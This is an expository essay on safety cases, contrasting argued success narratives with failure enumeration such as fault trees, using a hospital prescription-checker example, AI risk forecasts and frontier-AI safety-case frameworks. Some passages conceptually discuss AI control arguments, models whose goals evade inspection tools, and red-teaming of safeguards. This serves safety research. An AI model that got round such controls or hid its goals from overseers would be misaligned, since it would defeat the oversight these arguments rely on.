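# Arguing that an AI system is safe versus enumerating how it can fail

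## Safety cases and the two ways of building them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs a hazardous system, such as a reactor, an oil platform or a fleet of aircraft, usually writes the case. An independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may operate. British engineers have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, AI developers and governments have begun to apply them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Safety engineers disagree about where to start, and that disagreement has carried over to AI. A team can either follow the system through its normal operation and argue that each step will work as intended, or start from the harm and search for every route that leads to it.

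### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The author divides this claim into sub-claims that together are enough to establish it, then divides those until each is narrow enough to rest directly on evidence such as a test result, a calculation or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the top claim, and it is rarely a proof. As Hawkins (2025) points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, the evidence usually makes a claim probable but leaves some doubt.

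People who write safety cases often neglect the argument. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003), an engineer at the University of York, described safety cases that presented hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its causes) without explaining how these related to the safety objectives.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two more parts, which define what the top claim means. One is the objective, the definition of "safe enough". The paper's example objective limits the chance of an AI system causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people to one in ten million per year. The other is the scope, which specifies who may use the system, which safeguards are in place, and what changes would require a new case. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise,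 so a record of good practice or passed tests is not enough by itself. The case must also explain why that evidence implies an acceptable outcome.

Engineers commonly draw the argument as a diagram in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal"; a parallelogram holds the strategy by which lower goals support a higher one; and a circle, called a "solution", points to an item of evidence. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, gives the example "All credible hazards have been identified". A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions.

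The consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has only the three elements in its name. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example of a claim, "argue by considering safety of subsystems" of an argument, and a hardware reliability report of evidence. Adelard lets authors skip the argument where the audience already understands the link. This option is easy to misuse. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a CAE diagram for an AI system that gives no reasoning to connect its evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

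An engineer can use either notation to draw an argument that follows the system operating as intended or one that works through its hazards, so choosing a notation doesn't settle where to begin.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Safety cases are older than the diagrams, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace them to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In 1957 a plutonium production reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Under the Act of 1965 every nuclear plant needs a licence, and one standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case, according to Wilkinson (2002) in *Safety Cases*, a history by an Australian offshore regulator. The chemical industry followed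 after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a disaster at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. From 1984 British manufacturers had to describe in writing the major accidents their plants could cause and the measures they had taken against them.

The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the government accepted his conclusions at once. A minister told the House of Commons that they amounted to a new regulatory system in which operators would carry out "formal and comprehensive safety assessments" and present them to the regulator as a safety case (Hansard, 1991). Regulations made in 1992 required operators to show that they had adequate systems for managing safety, and that they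 had reduced or would reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that after November 1995 it would be unlawful to run an installation on the British continental shelf without a safety case that the regulator had accepted.

Safety cases gained an explicit argument in the 1990s. Researchers at York and at Adelard built GSN and CAE on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had analysed how people support claims in ordinary reasoning. Toulmin's scheme included rebuttals, the circumstances in which a claim would be false. GSN's core symbols do not include them, and the published standard added provisions for counter-arguments only in its third version, in 2021. By then GSN was widely used. Feakins and colleagues cite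 evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it.

The move to frontier AI began in March 2024, when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Safety Cases*, a framework for arguing that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. They sort the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is incapable of the harm (inability), outside measures would prevent it (control), the system would behave well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or other AI systems that have earned trust judge it safe (deference). Buhl and colleagues followed in October with an account of how companies and regulators could use such cases. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older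 tradition, welcome the interest but think the AI versions leave out much of that tradition. In their view, these versions mostly justify a finished model at release, whereas engineers in other industries start the safety case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system.

### The same system described twice

A success narrative is a safety case that follows the intended course of events and argues that each step will go as planned. Failure enumeration is a methodical search for the ways a system can cause harm, with the results recorded as a list, table or tree.

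Suppose that a hospital wants to use an AI system that checks prescriptions for dosing errors before a pharmacist releases them. As a success narrative, its safety case might run to five lines:

1. The checker is acceptably safe for use on this hospital's adult wards, where a pharmacist releases every prescription.
2. For each prescription, the checker receives the drug, the dose, and the patient's age, weight and kidney function from the hospital record.
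3. It compares the dose with the limits for that drug and that patient, and flags any dose outside them; in a trial on past prescriptions it flagged nearly every known error.
4. The flag appears on the pharmacist's screen before release.
5. The pharmacist reads the flag, then corrects the prescription or telephones the prescriber.

The first line is the top claim and the others are sub-claims, to which a full safety case would attach evidence. A team that started instead from the harm, a patient who receives the wrong dose, might write down the following:

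- The record holds a weight from an admission two years ago, and the patient has since lost 25 kilograms.
- Two products on the same chart both contain paracetamol. Each dose is within its limit and the total is not.
- The checker loses its connection to the record system, and the pharmacist takes the absence of a flag for approval.
- The checker flags so many harmless prescriptions that the pharmacist dismisses a dangerous one out of habit.
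- After some months the pharmacists stop making their own check of unflagged prescriptions, and errors that they used to catch reach the ward.

A sceptical reader of the narrative could discover the lost connection by doubting line 2, and the dismissed flag by doubting line 5. The remaining failures are harder to find from the text because lines 2 to 5 remain true when they occur. The checker did receive a weight from the record, and both paracetamol doses did fall within their limits. The pharmacists who grew lax still read every flag, but the problem is with prescriptions that have no flags, which the narrative doesn't cover. The list is incomplete too, since it omits cases where a doctor enters a prescription under the wrong patient's name or a false flag delays an urgent medicine.

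### Most real safety cases contain both

The two formats are less separate than the example suggests. Failure enumeration is an activity whose results can go into a safety case, which is a document. The hospital could argue hazard by hazard that the checker will not let through an overdose or a dose too small to work, and that it will not delay an urgent medicine. Hawkins builds the safety case for his insulin pump this way. The pump's hazard log has three entries (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), and the top claim is supported by one sub-claim for each.

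Kelly's example of a goal structure, for the control system of an industrial press, uses both approaches. One branch argues that the control logic satisfies all its safety requirements. The other argues, based partly on evidence from a fault tree, that the logic is free of every software hazard the engineers identified. Clymer and colleagues model their procedure on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each component can fail and what would follow. Developers name the unacceptable outcomes early on, look for ways each part of the system could cause them, and then argue that those failures are improbable. Even the inability argument begins with a team of testers listing the strategies by which a user or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe. According to Wilkinson, the law also requires enumeration, since the main requirement of every safety case regime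 is that operators show they have identified and assessed all the relevant risks.

The dispute is therefore about where to start, which affects what people look for. People who start from the top claim naturally look next for evidence to support each sub-claim, while those who start from a harm look for ways it could happen and then build the argument around what they find. Both approaches could produce similar diagrams, so it is hard to tell from a finished safety case how thoroughly anyone looked for ways the system could cause harm.

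Charles Haddon-Cave was the judge who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod and the 14 people aboard over Afghanistan in 2006. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained of military safety cases that set out to argue that an aircraft was safe "rather than examining why hazards might render a platform unsafe", and called them self-fulfilling prophecies. He considered the method invaluable and wanted to keep it under a new name, the "Risk Case". He agreed with Kelly and another York engineer, John McDermid, that the claim to defend was "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The change of wording is slight, and it matters only if it changes how people look for hazards.

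### Where the two sides part

Critics of the success narrative, of whom the engineer Nancy Leveson is the best known, argue that an author who sets out to show that a system is safe is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, say some criticisms of the method rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write the case once the system is finished. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

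A defender can answer that reviewers exist to catch what the author missed. How well this works depends on whether people notice an omission that nothing on the page marks. A pharmacist who read the five-line narrative might think of the paracetamol at once, or might accept each line because it is true and miss the omission. The same doubt applies to someone judging whether a list of failures is long enough.

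There is also disagreement about whether structured methods find more failures than experienced people do without them. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to each part of a process. Applying "late" to line 4 of the narrative identifies a failure that is on neither list above, in which the flag reaches the screen after the pharmacist has released the drug. One such finding does not show that the procedure is worth the effort, or that it works better than an hour's talk with the ward staff. Direct evidence on safety cases is scarcer still. Habli and colleagues found almost no research that tests whether they work, and observed that nobody has answered the same question for most other safety activities.

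Experience with pumps and platforms may not carry over to frontier AI. The insulin pump has three hazards in its log, but Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one for a general-purpose system that many people use in open-ended ways. Feakins and colleagues, who want AI developers to borrow far more from hazard analysis, concede that it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. A method that works well in the hospital, where the checker has one task and the staff know the ward, might therefore reveal a smaller share of the failures in a model whose uses nobody can list in advance.

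## Why both formats depend on a complete list

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to its causes. An engineer can use a mechanical rule to convert it into a success tree, which shows the combinations of working parts that prevent the same event. The conversion doesn't change the information in the tree. So if a success narrative and a failure enumeration cover the same events, they contain the same information, and a cause missing from one is also missing from the other.

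### Building a fault tree

The best-known manual of the method is *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst first chooses an unwanted event, called the top event, and states exactly what goes wrong and when. The analyst then finds the event's immediate causes, rather than its root causes, and connects them to it through a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. After completing this level, the analyst breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at "basic events", which need no further explanation or for which nobody has better data.

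Suppose a doctor prescribes too high a dose in the example of the hospital's prescription checker. The top event is that the dose leaves the pharmacy. This happens only if the checker fails to flag the dose and the pharmacist fails to notice it, so an AND gate joins those two events. An OR gate goes below the checker's failure, because the checker fails if the software either applies the wrong limit or loses its connection to the record system.

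An example from Vesely and colleagues shows how skipping steps in a fault tree can hide an important fault. A pump fills a tank in 60 seconds, and then a pressure switch should stop it by opening a relay. A timer is the backup. If the pump keeps running, the tank bursts. Students who draw this tree tend to jump from the burst tank to the pressure switch and miss the relay between the switch and the pump. The relay's contacts can stick closed and keep the pump running whatever the switch and timer do, and this fault accounts for 86% of the probability of a burst.

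A finished tree yields the cut sets, the sets of failures that together are enough to cause the unwanted event. A cut set is minimal if every failure in it is needed. The tank has five minimal cut sets: the relay alone, a defect in the tank alone, and three pairs that each combine the pressure switch with another part. Short cut sets show where a design is weak. *Fault / Success Tree Analysis*, part of the British military's Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, mentions a possible design target in which no single failure can cause the unwanted event.

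### Turning it into a success tree

The conversion relies on two rules of logic, De Morgan's laws. The negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B", and the negation of "A or B" is "not A and not B". To get the success tree, an engineer therefore replaces every event in the fault tree with its opposite, every AND gate with an OR gate, and every OR gate with an AND gate. The minimal cut sets of the new tree are the "path sets" of the old one, which are the minimal sets of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event will not occur.

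Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with a reactor that receives water through one valve from either of two pumps. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, which gives two cut sets. The path sets are "valve open and pump 1 running" and "valve open and pump 2 running". However, the guarantee covers only failures included in the tree. The example leaves out the pipes, and a burst pipe would stop the water even with the valve open and both pumps running.

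They also calculate the reliability of one system both ways. The system has two valves side by side. In each of two phases, at least one valve must open, and both must be closed afterwards. Each valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to open and a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close. The system fails if either valve sticks open, which can happen on four occasions, so the chance of failure is about 8 in 10,000. The calculation from successes has to add up three routes: both valves work throughout, one stays shut in the first phase while the other works, or one stays shut in the second phase while the other works. The total is a 0.9992 chance of success, which matches the first result but takes much more work to calculate.

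### One omitted cause

In the hospital example, the checker misses 1 in 100 wrong prescriptions (event C) and the pharmacist misses 1 in 20 (event P). If the two misses are independent, both occur for 1 in 2,000 wrong prescriptions. There is one minimal cut set, {C, P}, and there are two path sets, since it is enough for either the checker or the pharmacist to catch the error.

Suppose that the analyst has overlooked one thing. In 1 wrong prescription out of 500, the patient's weight on file is out of date, so that the excessive dose looks right (W). The checker and the pharmacist both read the weight from the same record, and it misleads both of them. The checker now lets the dose through if C or W occurs, and the pharmacist does so if P or W occurs. Engineers write OR as a plus sign and AND as a dot, which gives

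harm = (C + W) · (P + W) = C·P + C·W + W·P + W = W + C·P.

The middle terms drop out because W is enough for harm by itself.

| | Weight omitted | Weight included |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | {C, P} | {W}, {C, P} |
| Minimal path sets | {not C}, {not P} | {not W, not C}, {not W, not P} |
| Chance of harm | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 400 |
| Chance of catching the error | 99.95% | 99.75% |

The chance of harm is now 1/500 + 1/2,000, or about 1 in 400, five times the first figure. (The sum counts the overlap between the two cut sets twice, but the overlap is only one in a million.) Both formats had understated the chance of harm by the same amount. The failure list was missing an entry, while the success argument had both its entries but each lacked a condition. The inference "The checker works as designed, so the patient is safe" was sound in the first tree but is unsound in the second.

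Someone who does include the weight can still get the wrong answer by working up the tree one gate at a time. The checker's branch has a probability of about 1.2% and the pharmacist's about 5.2%, and multiplying them gives about 1 in 1,600. This treats the branches as independent, but they share a cause. When the checker misses an error, the pharmacist also misses it about 1 time in 5, not the original 1 in 20. Calculating from the cut sets avoids this mistake. Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems counts this as an advantage of that method but leaves the choice of method to the individual analysis. It also warns that dependent failures can cancel the benefit of a backup and change the result by several orders of magnitude.

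An omission also matters more as the rest of the system improves. Vesely and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers events with a probability of about 10⁻³ and ignores those of about 10⁻⁴, which is a minor omission at first. The engineers then duplicate the components, so that two events of 10⁻³ must coincide, and the calculated risk falls to 10⁻⁶. The ignored events now dominate, and the system is a hundred times less safe than its designers believe. The same would happen in the hospital if a new version of the checker missed a tenth as many errors. The calculated chance of harm would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, but with the wrong weights included it would fall only from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 490. Vesely and colleagues say that careless analysts reach absurd figures such as 10⁻¹⁶ this way, for systems that will in fact fail much more often in some way nobody considered.

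Sometimes the neglected cause is a precaution. In another of their examples, hardware faults have a one-in-a-million chance of making a system unavailable in a given month, but the operators also shut it down for five minutes every month to check it. Those checks cause about a hundred times as much downtime as the faults.

### The completeness premise

An OR gate represents the claims that each listed cause produces the event and that nothing else does. Engineers can often test the first claim. A success argument depends just as much on the second, because it rules out the event by ruling out every listed cause. This second claim is the completeness premise, the assumption that an argument or a list of failures leaves out nothing relevant. The GSN standard's sample assumption, "All credible hazards have been identified", is one version. Trials of the checker and audits of the pharmacists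 can establish the 1 in 100 and the 1 in 20, but they don't support the completeness premise unless they happen to include a patient with the wrong weight on file.

No list of the ways a complex system can fail is strictly complete. Vesely and colleagues call it "simply impossible" to identify every hazard or every component failure, alone and in combination. They say that even a fault tree, which engineers developed to enumerate failures, covers only the faults that its author considers most credible.

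Leaving out a cause always makes a system look safer than it is, while leaving out a safeguard makes it look more dangerous. If the hospital's tree omits a ward nurse who would catch half of the overdoses that leave the pharmacy, it overstates the harm to patients by a factor of two. A tree with gaps can therefore err in either direction, although a company that wants approval has a good reason to include its safeguards.

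### Why engineers prefer to model failure

Even if the two trees are equivalent, engineers nearly always draw the one about failure. Vesely and colleagues give several reasons, including that people agree more readily about what counts as failure. An airline that wants an aircraft to fly high, far and fast with a heavy load could argue for years about whether the compromise it received is a success, but nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. Success also tends to be a matter of degree (output, efficiency, usefulness), which is awkward to represent with gates that are either on or off.

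Their remaining reasons are that analysing failures takes less work. In theory a system can succeed or fail in infinitely many ways, but they say that in practice there are generally more ways to succeed, so there are fewer failures to analyse. One or two fault trees may cover all of a system's significant failures, even when modelling its success would take several hundred diagrams. For the Minuteman nuclear missile, analysts drew only three trees, two for kinds of unintended launch and one for accidental ignition of a motor, and found that building them meant examining the whole system.

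These are good reasons, but they are about clarity and effort. Vesely and colleagues don't argue that a fault tree contains anything a complete success tree would lack, and their algebra rules that out. They also have catastrophes in mind. The advantage of a clear top event mostly disappears for a system whose failures are gradual or disputed, such as an AI model that gives slightly worse medical advice than a doctor would.

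### The dispute over many-step arguments about AI

Estimating whether a long undertaking will succeed was a problem well before AI. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that an early calculation found the chance of taking astronauts to the moon and back to be unacceptably low. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

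People who forecast the risk of catastrophe from AI have had a similar argument for years. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A short version of his argument has three premises, all of which must hold: dangerous systems become feasible and affordable; safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; and the unsafe ones, once deployed, disempower humanity. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reply by Nate Soares (2021) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the same premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% for all three.

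Soares also objected to the structure of the argument. Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as requiring several things to go wrong together, so that any one of them going right would mean survival. A cautious person who gives each of six such premises an even chance gets a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe and a 63 in 64 chance of survival, whatever the premises are. Soares thinks that survival needs many things to go right, and that lacking any one of them could lead to ruin. To show how such an argument feels, Soares supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Giving these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% puts the chance of survival at 22.5%.

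De Morgan's laws can't settle this, because Soares's tree contains different events from Carlsmith's. Negating Carlsmith's tree gives a survival tree whose branches are the failures of Carlsmith's three premises, and it still puts survival at 95%. In a reply printed with the comments, Carlsmith rightly points out that the low figure for survival depends on humanity needing all three things, which is itself uncertain because a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. In the language of path sets, Soares's illustration may have left out some routes to safety. Carlsmith adds that some arguments do require several things to coincide, and that the skill is in dividing an argument into the number of steps it actually has.

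Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, had already named the general problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which criticises a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets were at 74%. Yudkowsky identifies three ways that splitting a forecast into stages distorts it. People don't revise their estimates for later stages enough when assuming the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also give middling probabilities to everything, so a longer list produces a smaller number.

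Two of these errors also appeared in the hospital example. Multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 20 when the two misses share a cause is a failure to revise the later stages, and leaving out the possibility of a wrong weight is a failure to consider other routes. The remedies are also the same, so "fallacy" may be too strong a word for the method itself. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made that point, and one quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

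A later exchange shows how hard the remedies are to apply. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and listed five things that might prevent catastrophe:

- nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%);
- ordinary training makes them safe (70%);
- better methods make them safe if ordinary training doesn't (70%);
- an alarming near miss leads governments to shut them down (60%);
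- the systems prove unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five safeguards to fail, so its estimated probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The blogger knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and said that each figure already assumed the other safeguards had failed. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, doubted that this was enough. The five stages leave out people who deliberately misuse an obedient system (which the blogger counted separately, at 8%), a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of influence with no decisive moment. Harms also doubted that anyone had identified every way humans could lose control.

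Harms concedes that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but gives an example in which it exaggerates a danger. The example divides the next century into years and assigns humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one. The chance of disaster over the century is then 63%. Whoever chooses the stages can push the answer up or down, even if they multiply correctly.

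Soares sees many routes to failure and few to success, while Vesely and colleagues say there are generally more ways to succeed. The contradiction is only apparent, because the count depends on how a system is built. Before anyone thought of the wrong weight, the hospital had one route to harm and two to safety, because the pharmacist backs up the checker. A car has little backup, and Vesely and colleagues invite the reader to list the many single faults that will immobilise one. Soares's picture of humanity's position resembles the car, and the blogger's resembles a hospital with five checkers in a row. Redrawing the tree can't settle their disagreement, which is about which safeguards exist and whether one cause could defeat several at once.

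### What each format prompts people to look for

Since the two formats are equivalent once they are complete, any advantage of one over the other must come earlier, while people are still filling them in. For each faulty component, fault tree rules require the analyst to ask whether it could fail under the conditions it was built for, or under other conditions, and whether it could work properly but receive a wrong signal from elsewhere. Asking about wrong signals at the checker and at the pharmacist leads to the same weight on file, and the algebra shows that a wrong weight defeats both checks. Someone writing the success narrative asks whether the checker receives a weight for every patient, finds that it does, and moves on without asking whether the weight is correct.

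A fault tree also leaves out some failures, because it includes only what contributes to its top event. An analyst who works back from an overdose has no reason to consider a false alarm that delays an urgent antibiotic. An analyst who follows the prescription forward reaches the pharmacist's call to the prescriber, and might well ask how long it takes. Critics add that trees built from component failures tend to miss accidents in which every part works as designed. This is the main objection from supporters of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that examines how the parts of a system control one another.

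Starting from several failures at once can also show that their remedies conflict. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) assumes that the transition to advanced AI has gone badly and considers which scenarios could have led there. Some are reasons for tighter control, such as restricting frontier models to governments and trusted parties. Others, in which a few people use AI to concentrate power, are reasons to spread access more widely, so a measure that makes one disaster less likely can make another more likely. The hospital faces the same problem if it makes the checker more sensitive. Fewer overdoses pass without a flag, but the pharmacist sees more false alarms and so dismisses more of the real ones. A narrative that defends each step separately could support the sensitive checker at line 3 and the attentive pharmacist at line 5 without anyone noticing that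 the first undermines the second.

The two prompts would lead a careful person to ask different questions. Whether people who follow either prompt actually find the missing cause is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied by removing branches from fault trees and asking people how complete the trees look.

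## The case for arguing that the system is safe

There is so little research on whether safety cases work that their defenders rely on reasoning. Habli and colleagues describe that reasoning as part explicit theory, such as Toulmin's, and part plausible common sense. Tim Kelly and John McDermid at York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at Adelard, worked out much of it in the 1990s. AI researchers such as Marie Buhl, Joshua Clymer and Geoffrey Irving have since adapted it. In their view, a list of possible failures, however long, isn't enough to decide whether to switch the system on. Someone has to reason from the list to a decision, and others can check that reasoning only if it is spelled out.

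### What an argument adds to the evidence

Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, uses a fault tree for an aircraft's wheel brakes. The top event is that all wheel braking fails without a warning to the crew, and the limit is 5 in 10 million per five-hour flight. The normal brakes fail with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and the alternate brakes with a probability of 5 in 1,000, and the product meets the limit exactly. But most of the figures are labelled "budgeted", meaning they are targets for the parts rather than measurements. The analyst also gives no credit to the emergency brakes or the warning system, which is cautious, and treats the normal and alternate brakes as independent, which they may not be. The tree contains no reason to accept any of these choices. Kelly concludes that whoever writes a safety case must state such judgements openly and argue for them.

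Evidence about an AI system is more scattered. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that draws on a report identifying the risks, a consultation of experts on which capabilities should count as red lines, the developer's own evaluations, a report by outside testers and a forecast of how much the model will improve after release. The case could have a gap even if each of these is sound, for example if the evaluations measure something other than what the experts had in mind. With an explicit argument, a reader can see which claim each piece of evidence supports and which claims lack evidence. A reader can also see when the argument stops applying. The sketch allows for a year of better prompting and surrounding software, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. Once the model improves beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

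Defenders also want the burden of proof to fall on developers, who, Kelly notes, know more about their products than regulators do. Under a rulebook, the regulator has to work out in advance what makes a system safe. Under a safety case, the developer has to do this, and gets no approval if it can't explain why its system is safe. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI, which changes faster than governments can rewrite rules. But they accept that a regulator must judge each case individually, that an inadequate case will sometimes pass, and that outsiders may never see the document.

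The burden of proof matters most for failures that nobody listed. In the hospital example, the developer could truthfully say "we have dealt with every failure on our list" while patients received overdoses because the weights on file were old. The claim that "the checker is acceptably safe" would be false in that case, so a developer who makes it has to answer for old weights even if nobody thought of them beforehand.

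A safety argument can lose this advantage in its supporting claims. In Kelly's sample argument, "Control System is Safe" rests partly on the claim that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated "all identified hazards", which excludes any hazard that nobody identified. A defender can reply that the argument states both claims, so a reviewer can ask what justifies the step from one to the other. *Safety Cases Explained*, an introduction on an AI forum, relies on capable reviewers with an incentive to think of odd cases, but concedes that some would still be missed.

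A search for failures needs a positive argument too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving works, expects safety cases to include evidence such as a red team (a group of testers who play the attacker) trying and failing to break a safeguard. That result is reassuring only if there is reason to believe the red team was capable and wanted to succeed. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about tests in general when they say that test aircraft not crashing is only one part of the evidence that a design is safe.

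### Training stories

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "training stories" in 2021 for judging plans to train a safe AI system. A training story describes how the developer expects training to go and what kind of model it will produce, so it is a success narrative that begins before the system exists. *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, a summary of the proposal by another forum member, divides a training story into two components, each with two parts.

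The first component is the training goal. It contains a specification, which describes how the desired model works internally as well as what it does, and an explanation of why any model that fits the specification would be safe and good at its task. The second component is the training rationale. It describes the constraints that every model produced by the training must satisfy, such as fitting the training data, and the "nudges", which are reasons to expect the desired model rather than another that satisfies the same constraints.

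Hubinger's example is a program that recognises cats. The goal is a model that uses the same kinds of visual cues as people, and the danger is a model that values classifying cats for its own sake, which could do equally well in training. Training might favour the intended model because using those cues is the simplest way to fit the data. Researchers could test part of this explanation, and it was wrong, because image classifiers rely on different cues from people. The summary counts this as a merit of the format. A developer who had said only that the program seemed harmless would have made no prediction to check.

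For advanced AI, Hubinger asks four questions of each story:

- Would every model that meets the training goal be good for the world?
- Would such a model be capable enough that other systems don't make it obsolete?
- Would the proposed training actually produce a model that meets the goal?
- Is the training feasible, given what it costs compared with other methods?

One plan, Microscope AI, is to train a model only to make predictions and then examine its workings, so that people can learn what it has discovered. The plan has a problem on the third question, because the model has to predict people, who pursue goals, and learning to do this might lead it to pursue goals itself. The developers could use inspection tools to reject such models, but they might then end up with one whose goals the tools fail to detect. The plan also has a problem on the second question, because people who have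 only learned from a model may not be able to compete with AI systems that act.

*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* (2022) contains further trials of the format, including one on a published plan to train AI systems in settings that reward cooperation and monitor them with similar tools. That trial stops at the specification because the plan does not describe any internal process that would make the cooperation reliable. Trying to tell the full success story was enough to expose this serious gap.

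The explanation of why the goal is desirable is harder to check, because it is a claim about every model that fits the specification. The obvious test is to look for a dangerous model that fits the specification, which is a search for failures. Hubinger also wants developers to ask, for each assumption, what would happen if it were wrong and whether the plan would fail safely or catastrophically.

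### Four arguments for a finished model

Clymer and colleagues explain their four kinds of argument that an already trained model is safe by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Neither the system nor its users can get round the safeguards |
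| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The system behaves as intended, even in situations that differ from the tests |
| Deference | The head of the security service vouches for the diamond | An AI adviser judges safety at least as well as people do, and does so honestly |

They expect developers to move down the table as systems become more powerful. They also rate sixteen specific arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would work for more powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

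An inability argument shows how Clymer and colleagues handle the completeness premise. The red team designs a safe "proxy task" for each strategy it has listed for causing a catastrophe. For instance, a model that cannot answer half of a set of questions about bioweapon development presumably can't guide a terrorist through it. The developers then train the model on human demonstrations of the task, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. Clymer and colleagues accept that the red team will inevitably miss some strategies, so they ask the developer to show that the team is about as good at finding them as real attackers and the AI system itself would be. They also want a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by showing that the model fails much easier versions of the task.

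This replaces a premise that is impossible to establish with a difficult one, but it works only for weak models. Clymer and colleagues say that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In 2024 AISI still considered capability tests sufficient for severe risks such as loss of control. Clymer has since pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their models as close to giving meaningful help with chemical and biological agents. For that danger, the argument has to show instead that the safeguards work.

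### Fewer assumptions against a clever opponent

A red team can't easily claim to match an opponent more capable than itself. Yudkowsky drew a lesson for such cases from computer security in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017). Coral, a security professional in the dialogue, imagines a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Random use at a billion inputs a second would not hit one of these before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to construct one, so a low rate of failure in ordinary use is weak evidence that the program is secure.

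Amber wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places. An attacker who has found the first two has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add little protection. Coral would rather not store the passwords at all. The computer can instead store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. The system then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

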